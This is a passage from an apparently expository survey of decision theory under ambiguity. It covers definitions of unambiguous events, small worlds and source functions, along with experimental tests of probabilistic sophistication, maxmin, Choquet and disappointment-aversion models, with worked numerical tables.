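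Kopylov's two main theorems use different definitions of a risky event. One is Epstein and Zhang's, which applies the idea of P4* to a single event and leads to probabilistic sophistication on risky acts. The other, due to Jiankang Zhang alone, applies the idea of P2. It counts an event T as risky if the ranking of any two acts that pay the same outcome throughout T does not depend on that outcome, and likewise for the complement of T. Zhang's definition leads to expected utility on risky acts, and it makes many events with known chances ambiguous for the Allais chooser. The dispute over benchmarks is therefore a choice between Savage's P2 and Machina and Schmeidler's P4*. P4* is better for isolating belief, because P2 also restricts attitudes to risk.

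Neither definition can find ambiguity without enough events to compare. If the only states are "red" and "black", both colours are unambiguous under Epstein and Zhang's definition, even for someone who values a bet on each colour at 0.1. This is because there are no two nonempty disjoint events outside either colour whose outcomes we could swap. Epstein and Zhang accept this result, since no choice among the available bets shows the kind of reversal they look for.

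### The known urn and the unknown urn

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. With utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing, a person values a bet on either colour at 0.5 if the ball is drawn from the first urn and 0.4 if it is drawn from the second.

The person is indifferent between the colours within each urn, so the probability of red must be 1/2 in each. If one probability covered both urns, a bet on red from either would yield the same lottery, and the person would value the two bets equally. Because the person values them differently, they are probabilistically sophisticated within each urn but not across the two. Both sides can agree that the unknown urn is the ambiguous one, since its weights sum to 0.8 and those of the known urn sum to 1.

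*Small worlds* (Chew and Sagi, 2008) builds a theory on this pattern, in which attitudes to risk depend on the source of the uncertainty. For example, suppose P(E) = 1/2 for both urns. The disappointment aversion weight P(E)/(1 + β(1 − P(E))) is then 0.5 for the known urn if β = 0 there, and 0.4 for the unknown urn if β = 1/2 there. An experimenter who assumed equal chances and measured β only with the unknown urn could therefore mistake dislike of ambiguity for disappointment aversion.

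An earlier paper by Chew and Sagi shows how to find these classes of events from choices. Two events are comparable if, after removing their overlap, one contains a part that the person would always exchange with the other. A small world is a collection of events in which any two are comparable. It also contains the union of all its events, and if one event is at least as likely as another, it contains both the matching part of the first and what is left over. The collection must be as large as these conditions permit. The union may be smaller than S, so a small world can describe what happens within a single event. If the axioms from their theory of exchangeable events hold and the small world contains the overlap of any two of its events, the person is probabilistically sophisticated within it.

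To combine small worlds, they suggest replacing the part of an act that depends on one of them with its certainty equivalent, whatever the act pays elsewhere. Suppose an urn holds 25 red balls, 25 yellow balls and 50 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Given that the ball is black or green, a person values a bet on black and a bet on green at 0.4 each, and uses expected utility for everything else.

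| Bet | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 |
| Black | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Red or green | 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Black or green | 0.5 × 1 | 0.50 |

The person prefers red to black, but adding green to both bets reverses the preference, as in Ellsberg's example.

A person may prefer to bet on one source of uncertainty over another even when they know equally little about each. Chew and Sagi imagine a choice between betting that the sixteenth decimal digit of √13 is even and betting that the sixteenth decimal digit of √14 is even. A Hong Kong resident might prefer to bet on √13, because in Cantonese "14" sounds like "die for sure" and "13" like "live for sure".

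Their approach identifies the small worlds but not which of them is ambiguous. In the two-urn case, each urn gives a collection that covers all the states, and an observer who saw only which events the person would exchange could not tell the known urn from the unknown one. Epstein and Zhang's definition can distinguish them if each urn has at least four kinds of ball. In their example, every event in the first urn is unambiguous, and every event in the second urn with probability strictly between 0 and 1 is ambiguous. But if the observer sees only bets on the second urn, all its events seem unambiguous.

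Chew and Sagi object that adding events to the model can also make Epstein and Zhang's definition fail. A dart lands in region A, B₁, B₂ or C. A person values an act at its average payoff, but multiplies that average by a factor slightly below 1 if A pays more than C and B₁ pays more than B₂. The person regards "the dart lands in the top half of its region" as an even chance, and values acts that depend only on the dart's height by their average payoff. Suppose the bottom half of A pays 1 and the bottom half of C pays 0, and the person can put a prize of 1 on the bottom half of either B₁ or B₂. If all the top halves pay 1, the average is 0.75, and the person chooses B₂ to avoid the factor. If the top halves pay −1, the average is −0.25, and the person chooses B₁ because the factor shrinks the loss. Because the choice depends on what the top halves pay, Epstein and Zhang's definition classifies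 the top half as ambiguous. The example is odd in that the person's taste for hedging reverses when the average is negative, but it shows that the events we include in the model can change which events count as ambiguous.

A single probability can also explain the 0.4 if it applies to the composition of the urn instead of the colour of the ball. Suppose the person thinks it equally likely that the unknown urn has 10 red balls or 90, and evaluates bets by the square-root version of the smooth model. A bet on red has an expected utility of 0.1 or 0.9. The square roots of these average about 0.632, and squaring that gives 0.4. *Second-Order Representations* (Evren, 2024) studies such beliefs. Different beliefs can imply the same choices before the person receives any news about the urn, so Evren identifies the belief from how choices change afterwards. Probabilistic sophistication in Machina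 and Schmeidler's sense still fails, because it requires a probability on colours that determines the value of every bet.

### Settling ambiguity before risk

Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, build Epstein's benchmark into a model. They observe that the leading models of ambiguity reduce to expected utility when a single probability describes all the uncertainty. This is true if the capacity or the priors express only ambiguity. Otherwise the Allais chooser, who has a single P but evaluates acts with a Choquet formula, is a counterexample.

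In most existing models, the person first evaluates an act under each plausible probability and then combines the results. Van Oosten and Wang reverse the order, so that the person first assigns the act one distribution of outcomes and then evaluates that distribution. In their example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Under the usual order, the person must value the bet on black for each of 61 possible compositions, whereas under theirs the person needs only one number for black and one for yellow. Suppose these numbers are 0.25 and 0.28. The table adds the squared-chance rule to the two ways of judging risk that Van Oosten and Wang consider.

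| Act | Prize in dollars | Assigned chance | Average payoff | Average square root of payoff | Squared chance × prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 4 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Bet on black | 6 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Bet on yellow | 5 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Sure payment | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who ranks by average payoff puts black first and the sure dollar last. The other two rules completely reverse this ranking, even with the same assigned chances. The chances assigned to black and yellow sum to 0.53, less than the known 2/3 chance for the two colours together, which expresses dislike of ambiguity.

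This also separates the two attitudes of the third person in the wheel table, who assigns red a chance of 0.4 and then squares it to get 0.16. Without ambiguity, the assigned chances would come from a single probability, so the person would be probabilistically sophisticated but could still make Allais's choices.

The two attitudes can still interact. A person may like to diversify when probabilities are known but not when they are unknown. Van Oosten and Wang show that a preference for diversification carries over to ambiguous acts if the matching probabilities satisfy the same inequality as Schmeidler's capacities. However, like their model of a source, this result needs events with known probabilities to separate risk from ambiguity.

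## Do people's choices satisfy these axioms?

Allais's and Ellsberg's examples each consist of two choices, which can contradict an axiom but cannot show how far a person's behaviour departs from it overall, or which weaker theory would fit better. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions with 50 choices from each of 154 people.

### Fifty portfolios

David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv designed the task for a 2014 article. Of its three states, subjects knew that state 2 had a 1/3 chance, but not how the other 2/3 was split between states 1 and 3. In each round, a subject divided a budget among three accounts, each of which paid out only if its state occurred. Prices changed from round to round, and at the end the experimenters paid each subject for one randomly chosen round.

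Ellsberg's pattern can appear in two such rounds. Suppose a subject chooses as follows.

| | State 1 (unknown) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, price of a token | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 1, tokens bought | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Round 2, price of a token | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 2, tokens bought | 10 | 30 | 20 |

In round 1, the subject spends 110. Buying 30 tokens for state 1 and 20 for state 2 would have cost only 100. If state 1 were at least as likely as state 2, that portfolio would give at least as good a lottery, and the subject could have spent the remaining 10 on more tokens. So a probabilistically sophisticated subject must consider state 1 less likely than state 2, which has probability 1/3. By the same argument, round 2 implies that state 3 has a probability below 1/3. But the probabilities of states 1 and 3 must add up to 2/3, so the subject is not probabilistically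 sophisticated. Dembo and colleagues prove that such choices can still fit maxmin expected utility.

People also make mistakes, so each subject gets a score for each theory instead of a pass or fail. Suppose someone buys portfolio A when B would have cost 10% less, and in another round buys B when A would have cost 5% less. No utility function that increases with tokens fits both choices. If we count only alternatives that cost less than 95% of the budget, A no longer counts as rejected in the second round and the conflict disappears, so this person's score is 0.95. In general, the score is the largest fraction to which we can shrink all 50 budgets and still find a utility function of the required kind. The test assumes no particular shape for the utility of money.

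The theories compared are these:

- Expected utility, with a probability of 1/3 for each state.
- Probabilistic sophistication, with the same probabilities. Other probabilities for states 1 and 3 fit no better on the whole.
- α-maxmin, which here gives a portfolio the value ⅔α u(lower) + ⅓u(x₂) + ⅔(1 − α)u(higher), where "lower" and "higher" are the payoffs in the two unknown states and x₂ is the payoff in state 2.
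- The whole multiple-prior class, which requires only that the person treat states 1 and 3 alike and respect dominance as far as the known chances determine it.

The table shows the percentage of subjects whose scores exceed each level.

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
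| α-maxmin | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Better of the last two for each subject | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Whole multiple-prior class | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

No subject's choices fit probabilistic sophistication perfectly, so none fit expected utility either. One subject fit the multiple-prior class, and only 20 fit any utility function that increases with tokens. The other 134 did not fit any complete and transitive ranking in which more is better, but their violations were usually small. The median subject's choices fit such a ranking once the budgets shrink by 3.6%.

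The scores also bound the share of subjects who fit disappointment aversion (expectiled utility), which Dembo and colleagues did not test separately. With equally likely states, expectiled utility includes expected utility and is probabilistically sophisticated, so between 28.6% and 44.8% of subjects would score above 0.9 under it.

Probabilistic sophistication fits 69 subjects better than α-maxmin does, α-maxmin fits 66 better, and the two tie for the remaining 19. One subject, who bought nearly equal amounts for the two unknown states in almost every round, scores 0.66 under expected utility, about the same under probabilistic sophistication, 0.85 under α-maxmin and 0.93 under the whole class.

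For most subjects, the best-fitting α is close to ½, the value at which the formula becomes expected utility, and the median is slightly above ½. But α alone does not measure dislike of ambiguity. The weights ½, ⅓ and ⅙ on u(lower), u(x₂) and u(higher) can come either from α = ¾ with a set containing every possible prior, or from pure maxmin with priors that give each unknown state between ⅙ and ½.

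### What unknown odds change

In a companion experiment, 168 people did the same task knowing that each state had a probability of 1/3. The distributions of their scores did not differ significantly from those of the people who faced unknown odds, either under expected utility (p = 0.23) or under probabilistic sophistication (p = 0.64). The comparison therefore found no significant evidence that hiding the odds made people less consistent with Savage's theory.

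Alternatives to expected utility improved the fit more when the odds were unknown. With known odds, moving from expected utility to probabilistic sophistication closes only about a sixth of the gap to a perfect score. Moving to the multiple-prior class when the odds are unknown closes more than half the gap for 80 of the 154 subjects.

A larger class always fits at least as well as a smaller one it contains, so some of this improvement is automatic. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated people who were probabilistically sophisticated apart from random errors. Allowing multiple priors improved the fit of real subjects more than that of simulated ones with equal scores, so the extra freedom alone does not explain the result. The 168 people who knew the odds would be another good control, because if we treated two of their states as if the odds were unknown, any improvement from multiple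 priors would have nothing to do with ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues do not report such a score.

The figure of 68.2% does not support any particular theory of ambiguity, because the class includes both preferences that violate certainty independence and the smooth model, which Dembo and colleagues did not test because its predictions depend on three unobserved functions at once. We also cannot tell from a low score whether a person was careless or had tastes that none of the theories describe.

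Paying for one random round may also have hidden some ambiguity aversion. Someone who bets on black in one round and on yellow in another is hedged if a coin toss decides which bet pays. Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li found that random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in an Ellsberg experiment. Dembo and colleagues think the problem is smaller here, because to hedge, subjects would have had to coordinate their choices across 50 different budgets that they saw one at a time.

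Someone who buys A when B is cheaper and B when A is cheaper wastes money by their own standards, so these choices count against P1 as a description of behavior but not as advice. Someone who buys equal amounts for the two unknown states gives up nothing that they would want back on reflection, so for anyone who finds Ellsberg's choices reasonable, this is evidence against probabilistic sophistication as advice too.

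### Chances in two stages

Probabilistic sophistication requires indifference between any two acts that yield the same lottery. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) tested this with 142 people and four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. Subjects chose a colour to bet on in each urn and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet if the offer was above the stated price, so subjects who understood the procedure had a reason to state their true value. The prize for a winning bet was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 subjects and 20 for the other 38, and Halevy paid subjects according to the results from all four urns.

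The composition of urn 2 is unknown. In the other three urns, the chance of winning is exactly one half. The table shows how two people would value these bets, with a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. One person applies the squared-chance rule first to each possible composition and then to the lottery over compositions. The other uses the square-root version of the smooth model.

| Urn | Number of red balls | Squared chances, stage by stage | Smooth model |
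|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 to 10, all equally likely | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A probabilistically sophisticated person would state the same price for all three, but 119 of the 142 subjects did not. Whether subjects did so was closely related to their attitude to the unknown urn. Of the 28 people who priced urns 1 and 2 equally, 22 also priced urns 1, 3 and 4 equally. Only one of the other 114 did. Among these 114, Halevy found two patterns in about equal numbers. In one, urns 1 and 4 are worth the same, as in the squared-chance column. In the other, the value falls as more of the uncertainty moves to the first stage, which resembles the smooth-model column.

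The result is awkward for anyone who equates ambiguity with a failure of probabilistic sophistication, since the failure occurred with urns whose chances were all known. It also contradicts the original maxmin and Choquet models, which assume expected utility for known chances. Halevy notes that the versions derived from Savage acts make no prediction about two-stage lotteries.

Later experiments suggest that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound risk are less tightly linked than Halevy found, and that Ellsberg's choices are more than a failure to multiply probabilities. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, most ambiguity-neutral subjects valued two-stage lotteries differently from equivalent one-stage ones. Almost a quarter of the subjects who treated them as equivalent were not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively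 trained part of the sample. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most of the students and policy makers combined known probabilities correctly when the calculation was simple enough, and the link with ambiguity was much stronger when the first stage was subjective.

Someone who sells the bet on urn 4 for less than the bet on urn 1 can calculate that both bets win half the time, so Halevy's result does little to weaken the case for probabilistic sophistication as advice about known chances. The quantitatively trained subjects are a harder case, because they multiply probabilities correctly and still care whether an urn's composition is known.

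### Different sources of uncertainty

People who violate probabilistic sophistication overall may still satisfy it for one kind of uncertainty at a time, as in Chew and Sagi's theory of small worlds. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a measurement method. They infer a probability for each event from choices among bets on a single source, such as one urn, and then estimate a source function, which converts those probabilities into the person's willingness to bet. Because they estimate the function instead of assuming it, they can detect caution, boldness or a mixture of both.

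Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used changes in stock indices instead of urns as the source of uncertainty. Their subjects violated probabilistic sophistication in a consistent pattern. They were ambiguity averse for likely gains and unlikely losses, and ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses.

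A single source function can reproduce all four attitudes in this pattern without violating constant-additivity. Suppose someone values bets with known chances by expected utility, but gives a stock-market event of probability p the weight 0.8p + 0.1, for p strictly between 0 and 1. Winning one unit of utility on an event of probability 0.9 is then worth 0.82, and winning it on an event of probability 0.1 is worth 0.18. Compared with known chances, which would be worth 0.9 and 0.1, this person is cautious about the likely gain and bold about the unlikely one. By constant-additivity, losing one unit on the unlikely event is worth −1 + 0.82 = −0.18, worse than the −0.1 of a known chance, and losing one unit on the likely event is worth −1 + 0.18 = −0.82, better than −0.9.

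This kind of evidence therefore counts against a single probability for all sources, but not against invariant biseparability. As advice, the requirement to treat all sources alike is easy to accept when a person prefers betting on √13 to betting on √14 because of a lucky number, but harder to accept when a person knows the contents of only one of two urns.

### Adding and multiplying chances

Certainty independence implies that a person is equally cautious however good the prospects are. In *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, Baillon and Placido (2019) tested this with an urn of 5 red balls, 5 black balls and 10 that were yellow or green, with at least one of each. The prize was 30 euros. They found each bet's matching probability, which is the known chance of winning that the subject thought equally good.

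Suppose a bet on yellow has a matching probability of 0.22. If the bet also wins on red, the chance of winning rises by 1/4 however many balls are yellow, so constant-additivity implies a matching probability of 0.47. If the experimenters instead remove the ten red and black balls, the chance of drawing yellow doubles however many balls are yellow, so homogeneity implies a matching probability of 0.44.

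Baillon and Placido recruited 78 students and excluded eight who repeatedly chose dominated options. On average, adding a known chance of 1/4 or 1/2 raised matching probabilities by 0.02 to 0.04 more than constant-additivity allows. The average deviations from homogeneity were similarly small, and subjects were again less cautious when their chances were better. But individuals differed widely. The table classifies the 70 remaining subjects by how their caution changed as winning became more likely, with a 5% margin for error.

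| When known chances are added | More cautious when chances are multiplied | No change | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| No change | 5 | 18 | 6 |
| Less cautious | 0 | 6 | 25 |

The 18 people in the middle approximately satisfied both invariances, but 14 of them were neutral to ambiguity, so they may have followed expected utility. Only 4 of the 29 ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied both. Variational preferences do not explain the other 25. These preferences satisfy constant-additivity, and where they violate homogeneity, they make a person more cautious as the chances are scaled up, as with the election bettor. The smooth model with a square root fits better in one respect, since it makes people less cautious when prospects improve by a constant amount.

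The test can be biased if people weight known chances unevenly, because their matching probabilities can then deviate even when their ambiguity attitudes are constant. Baillon and Placido estimate that this bias is below 5% in the tests they used to classify people, so they allowed that margin.

The second limit is that whether adding red counts as a mixture with a constant act depends on how we define the states. It does if the states are the possible numbers of yellow balls and each state yields a lottery with known chances. If the states are the colours of the ball, adding red improves the outcome in only one state. An invariant biseparable person may then give "yellow or red" any weight at least as high as the larger of the weights on yellow and red, unless we also assume that the person's priors agree about red. The experiment therefore tests Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of certainty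 independence. To test the version built from preference midpoints, we would have to find each subject's midpoints and then mix two equally good acts with a sure outcome.

These results do little to weaken the case for certainty independence as a rule people should follow, because that case was already weak. The axiom's best defence was that it lets an economist separate utility from the rest of the model, which gives the person choosing no reason to obey it.

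### Machina's reflection example

In 2009, Mark Machina proposed examples that challenge Choquet expected utility much as Ellsberg's challenged Savage's theory. In the reflection example, half the balls in an urn are numbered 1 or 2 and the other half 3 or 4, but the split within each half is unknown. The table gives the payoffs in units of utility.

| Act | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
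| A | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

D is A read from right to left, and C is B read from right to left. The information about the urn is the same in both directions, so someone who prefers B to A should prefer C to D. But A and B differ only in whether ball 2 or ball 3 pays 8 instead of 4, and so do C and D. In the Choquet formula, both comparisons therefore depend only on whether ρ(2) or ρ(3) is larger, so someone who prefers B to A must prefer D to C. The formula is consistent with the symmetry only if the person is indifferent between A and B and between C and D.

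A person could prefer B because half the balls pay 4 whatever their numbers are, while both halves of A are uncertain. But the uncertain half of B ranges from 0 to 8, whereas each half of A varies by only 4, which is a reason to prefer A. L'Haridon and Placido (2010), in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, found that over 70% of their subjects violated tail-separability, the Choquet condition that requires the ranking of A and B to match that of C and D.

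Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011), in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes*, show that Machina's examples also contradict maxmin, α-maxmin, variational preferences and the smooth model. Maxmin fails because it implies a taste for hedging. For every prior consistent with the known halves, A's expected utility is halfway between those of B and C. If B and C are equally good, A's lowest expected utility is therefore at least as high as B's. So a maxmin chooser may prefer A to B, but never B to A.

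Neither preference contradicts certainty independence. Let d be a quarter of the gap between the payoffs on balls 1 and 2, and e a quarter of the gap between those on balls 3 and 4. Suppose someone values an act at its average payoff minus 0.4(d + e + min(d, e)). B and C are then worth 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, and A and D are worth 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. This rule is constant-additive and homogeneous. It is also monotone, because raising one payoff by 1 raises the average by 0.25 and the penalty by at most 0.2. An equal mixture of B and C pays 2, 6, 6 and 2 and is worth 2.8, less than either act, so the person violates the hedging axiom but no other.

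The example therefore counts against the Choquet and maxmin models as descriptions, but not against the general invariant biseparable class. It also weakens the case for the two models as advice. Schmeidler restricted independence to comonotonic acts because mixing other acts can provide a hedge, and someone who prefers to have half the balls settled has a similar concern.

Machina later proposed an example with three outcomes and a single source of uncertainty, in which people choose between ambiguity about the higher outcomes and ambiguity about the lower ones. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* reports that subjects were not indifferent between the two. It offers an explanation that treats ambiguity as a two-stage lottery and applies Gul's disappointment aversion to it.

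### Is β constant?

Gul's theory adds a single number, β, to expected utility, so a person's choices among different bets should all give the same β. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt checked this using data from two earlier experiments. In one, 40 French students chose between monetary gains and between monetary losses. In the other, 51 Spanish students chose between medical treatments that offered different numbers of years of life.

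The experimenters first used tradeoffs to find seven outcomes, x₀ to x₆, equally spaced in utility. In the money experiment, they then found, for each intermediate outcome, the chance p that made a bet paying x₆ with chance p and x₀ otherwise exactly as good as that outcome. If x₆ has weight w in the bet, then β = (p − w)/(w(1 − p)). For example, if someone finds x₁ exactly as good as the bet with p = 0.1, then w is 1/6 and β is about −0.44. If the same person finds x₅ exactly as good as the bet with p = 0.95, then w is 5/6 and β is 2.8.

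The table gives the percentage of subjects with a positive β for each question, ordered from the smallest chance of the better outcome to the largest.

| Outcomes | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 37.5 | 57.5 | 75 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Losses | 5 | 22.5 | 40 | 52.5 | 72.5 |
| Years of life | 4.2 | 25.6 | 74.5 | 83.7 | 91.3 |

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt reject a constant β in all three domains (p < 0.001). They suggest that people with little chance of success do not count on it, so they feel little disappointment when they fail.

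Probabilistic sophistication and invariant biseparability allow any strictly increasing weighting function, so the rise in β along each row is consistent with them, but it contradicts disappointment hedging. A negative β at small chances also contradicts ambiguity hedging, because an equal mixture of bets on ten equally likely tickets is then worth less than any one of the bets. β was also significantly higher for gains than for losses, which is a problem for the biseparable formula because it gives an event the same weight for gains and losses.

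Evidence about betweenness, the other way to derive Gul's theory, is mixed. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt report that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho found systematic violations in 1994, but that Gul's theory fitted the same data about as well as prospect theory once random errors were allowed for. In 2006 Pavlo Blavatskyy argued that random errors could explain most of the violations found by then.

These results are evidence against a constant β as a description of people's choices, but they do not settle whether disappointment should influence choices. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1986 that it is rational to take disappointment into account if one expects to feel it. Others keep expected utility as the standard for good decisions. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt point out that both sides need to measure disappointment aversion, one to include it and the other to remove its effect. Suppose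 a patient finds living with back pain exactly as good as a treatment that gives a 0.9 chance of full health and a 0.1 chance of death. If full health has utility 1 and death 0, the utility of living with back pain is 0.9 under expected utility and about 0.82 if β is 1. Since β varies with the chance of success, a doctor who wants to make this correction should measure β with bets whose chance of success is close to 0.9.
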